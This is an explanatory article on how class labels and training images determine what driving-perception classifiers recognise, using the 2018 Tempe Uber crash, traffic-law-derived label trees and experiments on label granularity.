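# How class labels and training images determine what a vision classifier can be trusted to recognise

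## What a label set and a set of training images decide

A vision classifier is a program that takes an image, or part of one, and returns a name for what is in it. Cars use such classifiers to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and hospitals use them to read scans. Before training, the designers choose the possible names, called classes, which together make up the label set. They also choose the training images and pay people, called annotators, to mark each one with the right class. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program, nearly always a neural network, until its outputs match the marks, so nobody has to write rules for telling the classes apart.

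### From an image to a name

The last layer of the network produces one number, a score, for each class. With $K$ classes there are $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $p_k$ are all positive and add up to 1. If the labels are vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, and an image has scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, which sum to 11.76. The probabilities are then 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, and the classifier's answer is "vehicle". Training lowers the average of $-\log p_y$ over all the training images, where $y$ is the class the annotator chose for each image. This raises the score of that class relative to the others.

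The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a factor of $e^{-10}$ cancels. An image that resembles nothing on the list, and so gets low scores throughout, can therefore get the same 63 per cent probability for "vehicle" as an image that resembles a vehicle fairly well. Given an image of a deer, this classifier still divides all the probability among vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist.

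A deer is an unlisted object for this classifier, meaning that it belongs to no class in the label set. The classifier may give it the name of a listed class, or put it in a class called "other" or "unknown" if the designers added one. The system may also treat the deer as background, which in practice means ignoring it.

Image classification, object detection and segmentation all rely on a label set, but they handle background differently. Image classification gives one label to a whole image. Object detection draws a box around each object and labels each box. A detector examines many candidate regions, most of which contain only road or sky, and it needs a way to discard those. Some detectors include "background" as an extra class in the softmax. Others give each class its own yes-or-no probability, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, and drop any region where all of these are low. In the second design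 the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, but the system can't distinguish an object that scores low on every listed class from empty road. Segmentation labels every pixel, so the pixels of an unlisted object get labels from the list, or "undefined" if the list includes it.

Adding an "other" class is only a limited fix. The classifier learns that class from whatever examples the annotators put in it, and can still label an object unlike those examples as "vehicle". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods are designed to address this by flagging inputs that are unlike the training data instead of trusting the classifier's answer.

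### Classes as written rules

An annotator who sees a person pushing a bicycle across a road could label a pedestrian, a cyclist, or two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle. All three are defensible, so someone has to write down which one is right. If nobody does, and annotators split evenly between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" on images that look alike, the training loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. In a video of such a person, small changes from frame to frame will then determine which label gets the higher probability.

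The answers a classifier can give also depend on its list of labels. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes recordings from its cars for researchers. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, a documentation page for a software library that reads these recordings, gives five labels for the boxes around objects: unknown, vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. A bicycle without a rider has no obvious label. Waymo's more detailed labelling has 23 classes, including "bicyclist" and "bicycle", so an annotator can label the pushed bicycle separately from the person pushing it. For segmenting camera images, Waymo has 28 categories, including "ground animal" and "bird". This set therefore covers the deer, which the five box labels don't list. Class granularity is how finely a label set divides the world.

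Designers sometimes drop classes after annotators have used them. In nuScenes, another public collection of driving recordings, annotators drew boxes around animals, debris, objects that people push or pull, bicycle racks and ambulances. A table in the nuScenes paper (Caesar, 2020) maps all of these to "void" for the official detection task, so a detector built for that task has no class for them.

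The written rules for annotators can fill a separate document. Annotators of the driving dataset described in *Mixed Signals* (Luo, 2025) followed a labelling specification, which is reproduced in the paper's appendix. Scale AI, a company that sells annotation, tells customers in its *Writing Instructions* to include definitions, common errors and edge cases, and to keep revising until the instructions cover at least 90 per cent of the cases they see in their data. This is sensible advice for getting consistent labels at a reasonable cost. It is less reassuring for safety, because the cases left out may well include a pushed bicycle or a person in a mobility scooter, and annotators then have to decide for themselves how to label them.

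### What the images add

The training distribution is how often each class, and each condition within a class (night, rain, partial occlusion), occurs among the training images. The share of all examples that belong to one class is its class prior, and the prior in training may differ from the prior in operation. It matters because of Bayes' rule. For an image $x$ and a class $k$ with prior $\pi_k$,

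$$p(k \mid x) \propto p(x \mid k)\,\pi_k,$$

so when an image fits two classes about equally well, a classifier that has learned its training data faithfully will favour the commoner one.

Classes appear at very uneven rates in driving data. The *data card nuScenes* lists 1,166,187 annotated objects, of which 88,519 are trucks (7.59 per cent), 12,617 are motorcycles (1.08 per cent) and 638 are police vehicles (0.05 per cent). The counts also depend on how the labels are defined. nuScenes treats the rider as an attribute of the cycle, and the card lists 17,345 cycles without a rider and 7,331 with one. Neither attribute identifies a bicycle that somebody is pushing, so these figures can't be used to count them.

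Designers usually check the result with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class gets each possible label on a set of test images. A row for pedestrians might show 90 in 100 labelled "pedestrian", 6 "cyclist" and 4 missed. The table has no row for an unlisted object, because the people who annotated the test images used the same list of labels as the classifier. Each row is also an average, which can hide poor results on a small group. If 20 of 1,000 test pedestrians are pushing bicycles, and a classifier gets 970 of the other 980 right but only 5 of the 20, it scores 97.5 per cent on pedestrians overall and 25 per cent on pedestrians with bicycles. A group like that, inside a labelled class but with much worse results than the class average, is called a hidden subclass.

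### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 struck her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system still under development. The system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account, published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States.

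Uber limited its testing in Tempe to routes it had mapped beforehand, on urban and rural roads but not highways. The system could drive at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. Engineers call these intended conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The crash happened within these limits, on a dry road with street lighting.

The system had four labels for detected objects: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". The software used the label to predict where an object would go next. If an object in a traffic lane was labelled "vehicle" or "bicyclist", the software gave it the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. A pedestrian got a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software might still predict a crossing from the person's observed movement, if it kept detecting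 the person and kept the label "pedestrian". When an object had a goal, the software combined it with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict a path. When the label changed, the software discarded that history and started a new one.

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) picked her up 0.4 seconds later. NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

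| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
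| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, as if she would stand still. She kept walking, and at 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked and the system detected an emergency.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much harder the car had to brake because of the delay. At first detection, it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph, so gentle, steady braking at roughly 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. With 1.2 seconds left, it had about 22 metres, and stopping within that distance would have taken more than 8 m/s², above the 7 m/s² limit Uber had set on the system's braking.

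### What the labels caused and what they did not

Uber's system had a "pedestrian" label but failed to apply it to Herzberg, who had a bicycle beside her. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the system's failure to settle on a single consistent class. To catch the fault, the paper offers a sample requirement that a new object get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The paper also shows the fault outside Uber's system. In a few frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector's label for one road user changes from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" in under a tenth of a second.

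A steady label would probably have helped in Tempe, but a label can be steady and still wrong. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, whenever the label lasted long enough to produce a moving path, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the neighbouring lane, when she was crossing it. The changing labels hid her movement because the tracker discarded her earlier positions at each change. Had it kept them, it would have recorded something moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever the label. The fault lies in how the software used the labels, and engineers can repair it without changing the label set.

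The NTSB's account is a little unclear about the role of the missing crosswalk. One passage says that the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Another says that it could identify pedestrians in such places but would not assign them the goal of crossing. The second reading fits the described design better, and if it is right, the omission was in the path prediction. Either way, Uber knew that people crossed there, but its software had no provision for it. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course had them practise with motorised dummies.

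After the crash, Uber changed the tracker to keep an object's history when its label changed, and made crossing mid-block a possible goal for pedestrians. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is Uber's own result. Because the new version also contained other changes, the test cannot show how much each repair contributed.

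We also cannot learn much about training images from the crash. The investigators did not describe the images used to train Uber's classifier or the instructions given to its annotators in either document, so we can only guess whether it had learned from too few people pushing bicycles, or from inconsistent labels for them. Every label the system gave Herzberg after the first came from the lidar, and she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact.

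Several causes had nothing to do with labels. Uber feared false alarms, so it designed the system to hold back the brakes for one second after recognising an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's braking limit. In such cases the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

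The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with 1 second left. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lax oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Not everyone is comfortable with putting the operator first. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs produced by other people's design choices. Tempe is one of two worked examples in their paper, *What's my role?*

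It seems that the labels delayed the response until a mild one was no longer enough, and that neither the brakes nor the operator then made up for the delay, with no backup in place. Uber could have examined each of these weaknesses beforehand. The usual place to do so is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where designers disagree

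Much of the disagreement is about which classes belong on the list. Automotive Testing Technology International reported on guidelines from Argo AI, a self-driving company, and the League of American Bicyclists. The first guideline is to make cyclists a distinct class because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users. If behaviour determines the classes, it is unclear whether a person pushing a bicycle, who moves like a pedestrian but looks partly like a cyclist, should also have a separate class. Other designers would base the classes on traffic law or on how badly a collision would injure someone.

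Engineers also have to decide how narrow the classes should be. A narrow class can allow a more precise prediction of how an object will move, but it has fewer training images and more similar classes to confuse it with. Some engineers doubt that a car should depend on names at all when it decides whether to brake, since a solid object in the lane is a reason to slow down whatever it is called. Whichever classes they choose, engineers must also decide whether the training images should mirror ordinary traffic, in which almost nobody pushes a bicycle across a dark road, or include far more such people than a car will ever meet.

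## Deriving the classes from traffic law and collision risk

One way to choose the classes is to separate two kinds of object only if the car must treat them differently. A driver has the same duties towards a taxi and a truck, so one class can hold both, although they look different. A pedestrian and a deer need separate classes because the driver may have to give way to the pedestrian but has no such duty towards the deer.

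### When two classes can share a label

A rule from decision theory makes "treat differently" precise. Write $C(a,j)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ when the object really belongs to class $j$. The car cannot be sure of the class, but it has the classifier's probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ for the image $x$, so it should choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_j C(a,j)\,p(j \mid x)$$

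Suppose that classes 1 and 2 cost the same under every action, so that $C(a,1) = C(a,2)$ whatever $a$ is. Their share of the sum is then

$$C(a,1)\,p(1 \mid x) + C(a,2)\,p(2 \mid x) = C(a,1)\,\big[p(1 \mid x) + p(2 \mid x)\big].$$

Only the total in the brackets matters, and that total is the probability of a single class covering both. Merging the two therefore leaves the expected cost of every action as it was, and the best action with it. (The costs may even differ, as long as the difference is the same for every action, because adding a fixed amount to all the options can't change which one is cheapest.)

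A car with an object in its lane can brake hard or drive on. Suppose braking has an expected harm of 1 whatever the object is, because a following vehicle might hit the car from behind. Driving on has a harm of 0 if the object is a plastic bag and 1,000 if it is a person. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also make hitting a person far worse than braking for a bag. If the classifier assigns a probability of 98 per cent to "plastic bag" and 2 per cent to "person", driving on has an expected harm of 20, against 1 for braking, so the car should brake. With these figures, it should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 0.1 per cent. A planner (the software that decides how the car moves) that receives only the most likely label, "plastic bag", would drive on.

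That difference also matters when classes are merged. Suppose a sheet of newspaper has the same costs as the bag, and the probabilities are 0.3 for the bag, 0.3 for the newspaper and 0.4 for a person. The most likely label is "person", but if the bag and newspaper are merged into "litter", it becomes "litter", at 0.6. Under the expected-cost rule, the car brakes in both cases, since 400 is more than 1. So the result holds for a planner that weighs the probabilities, but is not guaranteed to hold for one that acts on a single label, as Uber's path prediction did.

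Two objects may also need separate classes even if they call for the same action when identified with certainty. Suppose driving into a fallen branch has a loss of 50. The car should then brake if the probability of a branch is above 2 per cent, or if the probability of a person is above 0.1 per cent. If the classifier gives a 99 per cent probability to "plastic bag", the car should brake if the remaining 1 per cent is for "person" and drive on if it is for "branch". With a single class for branches and people, the car could not distinguish these two cases.

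Confusing two classes can also be worse in one direction than the other. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) gives the example of a child and a dog. A car that mistakes a dog for a child brakes harder than necessary, but one that mistakes a child for a dog may brake too little or too late. With penalties like those above, the second mistake could be a thousand times worse than the first, yet a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. The usual training loss, $-\log p_y$, doesn't distinguish between them either, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on which wrong class received the rest.

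### From the road code to a tree of classes

Nobody has a table of $C(a,j)$ for everything that can appear on a road. Mori and colleagues use traffic law as a partial substitute, since it already sets out what drivers must do about many kinds of object. They arbitrarily chose the German road traffic code (StVO) as their example and apply it to an ordinary car without special rights.

The researchers begin by listing every duty in the code and splitting each one by the objects it mentions. Section 26, for instance, requires vehicles at pedestrian crossings to let pedestrians cross the carriageway. They attach that duty to the category "pedestrian". The rule requires no action towards the carriageway itself, but a car must perceive the carriageway to obey the rule, so they give "carriageway" a duty of perception. They add duties that the code leaves implicit, such as not hitting harmful objects.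 They leave out anything that changes over time or depends on how objects relate to each other, such as the colour of a traffic light or a queue of vehicles.

Many of the resulting categories overlap. A bus is a vehicle, so every duty that applies to vehicles applies to it, along with any that apply only to buses. The researchers find these relations using WordNet, a database of English words that records which meanings are more specific cases of others. They then merge categories with identical duties, so that each remaining category has a unique list of duties.

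The researchers next arrange these lists in a tree. The empty list, for objects the code doesn't regulate, is the root. They add the others from shortest to longest, placing each under the most specific category whose duties it fully contains. A category with duties {A, B} goes under {A}, if {A} is already in the tree. Sometimes two parents qualify. For example, {A, B, C} could go under {A, B} or {B, C}. The researchers settle such cases using the German catalogue of traffic fines. Mori (2024) works through this example in his dissertation, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, and picks {B, C} if breaking C carries a heavier penalty than breaking A. The 2023 paper words the rule as a comparison of the duties each candidate lacks, which, read literally, would select {A, B}. The dissertation's version seems better, since a car that could identify only the parent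 category would still observe the duty with the heavier penalty.

The law mostly tells drivers to avoid collisions without ranking them, so Mori and colleagues add a second layer for safety. They separate vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, from people inside cars, whom a crush zone protects. They also divide obstacles by whether hitting one would probably injure somebody, which they judge roughly from its size and rigidity. Their example is a moose and a bird, which the traffic code does not distinguish, although a moose would damage a car far more. They also consider unpredictability, since an animal may suddenly change direction, but place it below severity in the tree because the car cannot avoid every collision. This layer partly provides the distinction needed above between the branch and the person, which both carry the duty "do not hit" but differ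 in how much harm a collision would cause.

Classes defined by duties can group objects that look very different. A tree and a wall, for example, may share every duty but have little else in common that an annotator or a neural network could recognise. The last layer therefore adds names for things people can recognise, taken first from the code and then from public driving datasets. On this account, confusing two names within the same legal and safety category does no harm. Mori's example is confusing taxis with trucks.

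If the law counts a person walking a bicycle as a pedestrian, the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe would belong in this layer's pedestrian category, and the car must treat her as a pedestrian whatever she looks like. Designers can still add "person pushing a bicycle" as a visual name under that category. Annotators then have an unambiguous label, and the car's legal duty stays the same even if the classifier's output switches between the two names.

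### The counts, and how they compare with existing datasets

The code yields 39 legal categories on seven levels. The safety layer adds six categories and one level. The visual layer adds 55 names from the code and 25 from datasets.

These parts do not add up to the totals that Mori and colleagues give in their discussion. They report 49 legal and safety categories, but 39 and 6 make 45, and they report 100 perceptual categories, but 55 and 25 make 80. In the dissertation, Mori gives 45 and 80, for a total of 125 on nine levels, so the figures in the paper are probably mistakes. The dissertation also contains a mistake, because its chapter conclusion lists only 55 categories for the visual layer. The two works also differ on the sources of the 25 dataset names. In the paper, five come from detection datasets and 20 from segmentation datasets, while in the dissertation these numbers are swapped.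 These errors do not affect the method, but 45 and 80 are the numbers to use.

| Label set | What gets a label | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software in Tempe | Tracked objects | 4 |
| Waymo, boxes | Objects | 5 |
| nuScenes | Objects | 23 |
| Waymo, camera segmentation | Pixels | 28 |
| Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images | Pixels | 66 |
| Mori, legal and safety categories | Objects and places | 45 |
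| Mori, with visual names | Objects and places | 125 |

Mori and colleagues take the gap between their counts and those of nuScenes (23 classes) and Mapillary Vistas (66) as a sign that current datasets neglect law and safety. The counts alone are weaker evidence than they look. The 125 include general categories as well as the specific ones beneath them, so no classifier would have to choose among 125 alternatives. About half of the 39 legal categories are things a car can't collide with, such as areas where stopping is prohibited, which nobody would draw a box around. The remaining 20 or so legal categories and the six for safety make about 26, close to the 23 in nuScenes. However, the tree leaves out the different kinds of traffic sign, of which one specialised dataset distinguishes 313.

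The stronger complaint is that existing label sets separate cars from trucks, a distinction that often doesn't matter to the law, while some omit distinctions that matter for safety. For example, the official nuScenes detection task discards animals, but Mori's tree separates them because they move erratically and a large one can injure the people in the car. Mori and colleagues also describe the datasets' class definitions as inconsistent with one another, so a developer who trains on two datasets first has to decide how the labels of one map onto the other.

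### Scoring a classifier by what the car must do

The tree shows which confusions break a rule, but not how likely a given classifier is to make the car break one. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates this probability for a simple road. A car drives along a row of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The pavement contains a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier. The paper expresses these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

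At every step the classifier gives the car one label, and the car trusts it. "Pedestrian" makes it prepare to stop, "object" makes it slow to a crawl, and "empty" makes it speed up, by at most one unit of speed per step. The confusion matrix supplies the probability of each label given what is really there. Adding up the probabilities of all the labels that lead from one state of the car (its position and speed) to the next gives

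$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} C(y, x),$$

where $x$ is the true class, $O(s_1,s_2)$ is the set of labels that take the car from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and $C$ here stands for the confusion matrix, not for cost. Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Standard software then computes the chance that the car meets its requirements.

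One of their examples shows how sharply errors can accumulate. The classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as "object" with probability 2/15 and as "empty" with probability 3/15. Starting at speed 10, the car has to slow down at each of nine steps and then recognise the pedestrian at the tenth. Either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it slow down at the first nine steps, but only "pedestrian" is correct at the tenth. The chance of stopping correctly is therefore $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 9 per cent. (Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, with the decimal point one place too far to the right.) Whether two classes can share a label thus depends on the decision the car faces at that moment, as well as on the objects.

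Badithela and colleagues use the same model to test the common safety-engineering practice of maximising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds. Higher recall usually comes with lower precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct. In the model, raising recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there is none, which violates a different requirement. They conclude that maximising either measure cannot satisfy all the requirements. This is true of the requirements as written, but those do not reflect how bad each violation is. If the violations were weighted as in the plastic-bag example, a designer would accept a great many needless stops to avoid one missed pedestrian.

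A follow-up paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), replaces the object classes in the confusion matrix with statements such as "there is a pedestrian between 10 and 20 metres away". If the car would stop whether there was one pedestrian or five, detecting four of the five is enough. The statements should match the distinctions the planner acts on, so if it also reacted differently to bicycles or cones, those would need their own statements. This applies the principle of merging by treatment to testing instead of training.

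*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis at Caltech, tests the idea on nuScenes. It reduces the dataset's 23 classes to two, pedestrian and obstacle, and scores a detector that uses only lidar. Of 23,500 annotated pedestrians, the detector labelled 14,884 correctly (63 per cent), labelled 650 as obstacles (3 per cent) and missed 7,966 (34 per cent). For this detector, at least, better class names would address the mislabelled pedestrians, a much smaller group than the missed ones.

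The chapter also describes how grouping detections too coarsely can hide missed pedestrians. If the detector is scored only on whether it found some pedestrian within a ring around the car, finding one behind the car makes up for missing one in front. Scored this way, the detector got 72 per cent of the pedestrian-only cases within 10 metres right. When Badithela divided the ring into segments about as wide as a car and scored each separately, the figure fell to 65 per cent.

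The calculation can also start with a requirement on the car and derive a requirement on the detector. In one example, the car must meet its pedestrian requirement with a probability of at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$ at a distance of $d$ units from the crosswalk. The detector must then recognise at least a fraction $1.02 - 0.063d$ of pedestrians, which is about 96 per cent at one unit. For other obstacles, 30 per cent is enough. A developer can test a detector against these two thresholds, which reflect the different requirements for a child and a dog.

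This method assumes that nothing around the car moves, that the car knows exactly where each object is, and that errors at successive steps are independent. A real detector that misses a person in one frame will often miss them in the next for the same reason, while a tracker can keep following a person through a frame in which the detector fails. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* acknowledges that its probabilities fall far short of the 0.999999 or more that safety engineers often expect, and attributes this partly to having no tracker and using a lidar-only detector. The method shows how to connect a label set to a safety requirement, but its figures are not estimates for a real car.

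### Where the legal derivation is weak

Mori and colleagues tested their method on one country's traffic code. They argue that it would work on any legal text, but they do not know how similar the resulting trees would be. If the trees differ much, a manufacturer would need either a label set for each country or one fine enough to serve them all, and finer classes reduce accuracy.

The omission of changing attributes is more serious, because so many duties depend on them. Whether drivers must stop at a traffic light depends on its colour, and whether they must make way for an ambulance depends on whether its lights are flashing. A police officer directing traffic can override both signs and signals. Mori replies that adding traffic signs would be straightforward, since the code lists them and separate systems usually recognise them, but he accepts that attributes and relations need further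 work. The duty in Section 26, for example, applies to pedestrians *at a crossing*, but the method keeps "pedestrian" and drops the place. Uber's software mishandled this relation between pedestrian and place in Tempe, by tying its prediction that a pedestrian would cross to the presence of a crosswalk. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods for building rules with such conditions into a car's software.

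Nobody has shown that a car drives more safely with these classes. The dissertation develops a validation method that alters the list of detected objects and checks whether a network trained on human driving then predicts different behaviour. Mori could not apply it to the classes, because no public dataset has the labels and the prediction networks would have to use them. Even a successful test would show only that human drivers react to a distinction, not that their reaction is safe. He gives a "tentative yes" to his research question, whether one can systematically identify the classes needed for safe driving. He also points out that nobody has validated the classes in existing datasets either, and that those classes come without any supporting argument. This is a good reason to prefer a derived list as a starting point, but it doesn't support his further claim that such a list is likely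 to make driving safer.

Fines are also an imperfect measure of danger. They reflect blame and deterrence as well as harm, and they cannot rank a moose as more dangerous to hit than a bird. The safety layer is meant to fill such gaps, but it relies on the researchers' own judgement of size and rigidity. The researchers suggest that accident statistics could replace this judgement.

The law may require distinctions that an image does not show. If a rule requires extra care around children, a classifier has to distinguish a tall twelve-year-old from a short adult at 60 metres. The sign marking the start of a built-up area may be out of view a kilometre later, so a map is a better source than a camera for whether the car is still in that area. Mori and colleagues note that cameras suit classification better than lidar or radar, which matters at night, when cameras capture the least.

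Assuming the stricter category whenever the classifier is in doubt works only where a single stricter category covers every duty that might apply. Mori therefore searched the tree for legal categories with exactly one other legal category beneath them, and found four. He excluded those concerning motorways and built-up areas, because a wrong guess there would mean a large error in the permitted speed, and two were left. Almost everywhere else in the tree, mistaking one legal category for another means breaking a rule.

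## Few broad classes or many narrow ones

If a car brakes for anyone in its lane, its classifier does not have to distinguish children from adults. The designers could train it on a single class, "person", or on "child", "adult" and "wheelchair user" and then combine the three outputs. The car's planner can use either classifier, so the choice depends on which one recognises people more reliably and which one's weaknesses are easier to find.

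### The case for each

Broad classes get more training images each. A collection of 30,000 pictures of people might include only 200 of wheelchair users, and a large network can memorise 200 pictures without learning much that helps it recognise new ones. Using broad classes also leaves fewer similar classes to confuse. $K$ classes form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the four labels in Uber's software form 6 and the 23 in nuScenes form 253. Splitting a class adds the pairs that look most alike, such as a child and a short adult. Annotators also disagree less about broad labels, and testers need fewer images overall because there are fewer classes that each need enough test images.

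One argument for narrow classes is that a network must learn more features to tell them apart. If nearly everyone in the training images is walking, a network can get a low loss on "person" by detecting legs, and it may then miss someone in a wheelchair with a blanket over their knees. A network that has to separate wheelchair users from people on foot must also learn about wheels and seated postures. Narrow labels also help testers, because the confusion matrix then has a separate row for wheelchair users. Designers can merge narrow labels later with little effort, but splitting a broad one means paying annotators to look at the images again.

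### Adding the probabilities

An object can't be both a child and an adult, so the probability that it is a person is the sum of the probabilities of the narrow classes inside "person":

$$P(\text{person} \mid x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{person}} p_c$$

Suppose a classifier gives an object scores of 0.30 for "child", 0.25 for "adult", 0.40 for "post" and 0.05 for "other". "Post" has the highest single score, but "child" and "adult" add up to 0.55, so "person" scores highest when the two are combined. "Post" ranks first among the narrow classes only because the classifier did not clearly separate child from adult and split the probability for "person" between them.

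Software that picks the highest score before grouping the classes will treat this person as a post. A detector that discards any box whose best class scores below 0.5 would drop the object, even though it is more likely than not a person. A planner that receives all the probabilities and takes into account how harmful each error would be avoids both mistakes.

Adding class probabilities works for softmax. But a detector with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class might give "child" 0.6 and "adult" 0.7. These add up to 1.3, so at least one must be wrong, and the designers need another way to combine them.

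### Experiments on the same images with different labels

Narrow labels had an early success in medicine. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues published a network in *Nature* that told malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The task was binary, but they trained the network on highly specific disease labels. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, call those labels crucial to its performance, which they describe as on par with dermatologists. According to *A novel approach toward skin cancer classification through fused deep features*, Esteva's team trained the network on 129,450 clinical images and compared it with 21 board-certified specialists. Measuring how much the labels contributed, however, would require comparing two networks trained on the same images with different labels, not comparing one network with doctors.

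In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) compared training on broad and narrow labels across five tasks. For each task, they trained one convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, on the broad labels and another on the narrow labels, changing only the last layer. They then scored both networks on how well they identified the broad classes.

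| Broad question | Narrow classes | Accuracy, broad labels (%) | Accuracy, narrow labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 10 | 98.42 | 99.20 |
| Dog or cat | 10 | 92.68 | 94.67 |
| Fruit or vegetable | 17 | 89.65 | 93.15 |
| Which of 10 animal groups | 50 | 81.42 | 83.44 |
| Which of 20 groups | 100 | 85.04 | 85.05 |

(Other tables in the paper give 94.87 for dogs and cats.) On fruit and vegetables, the narrow labels removed about a third of the errors. On the three tasks with two broad classes, a network trained on narrow labels with less than 40 per cent of the images did better than one trained on broad labels with all the images. A developer short of money might gain more by relabelling old images than by collecting new ones.

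The 20-group task is the exception, and the case of cars may be closer to it than to the dog-or-cat task. Adding a layer to the network trained on broad labels improved accuracy on the 20-group task by 1.29 points, far more than switching to narrow labels did. Chen and colleagues suspect that narrow labels bring diminishing returns here, because a network that must separate 20 broad classes already has to learn many features. One of the 20 is "people", with the narrow classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. These classes come close to separating children from adults, but the accuracy figures cover all 20 groups together.

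The gains also depend on correct narrow labels. In the animal-or-vehicle task, Chen and colleagues gave some images a random narrow label within the correct broad class. Randomising 1 per cent of the labels reduced the gain from 0.78 points to 0.52, and randomising 3 per cent reduced it to 0.13. At 10 per cent, accuracy was 0.30 points lower than with broad labels. Annotators who disagree about whether to call someone a child or an adult could easily reach that rate, even if they always get the broad class right.

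These researchers took the top narrow label and looked up its broad class, which in the example above gives "post". Adding probabilities instead might have made the narrow labels look slightly better.

### Why narrow labels might help

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* In their model, an image consists of many patches, each a list of $d$ numbers, and a patch contains either a feature or only noise. All members of a broad class share a common feature, and each of the $k$ subclasses also has its own feature. An easy image has about as many patches with the common feature as with the subclass feature. A hard image lacks the common feature, so only the subclass feature identifies it. It also contains faint traces of the opposite class and a patch of strong noise. An image in which a parked car hides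 all of a wheelchair user except one wheel would be something like a hard image.

During training on broad labels, the network's response to a feature grows whenever that feature appears in an image of the class. The common feature appears in every such image and a given subclass feature in only one in $k$, so the response to the common feature grows about $k$ times faster. Once it is strong enough to classify the training images, at a level of roughly $\log d$, little error remains to drive further learning. The response to a subclass feature is then at most about

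$$\frac{\log d}{k},$$

which is too weak to be of use when $k$ is large. With narrow labels, the network has separate outputs for each subclass. Within one subclass both features appear equally often, so the responses to them grow at similar speeds.

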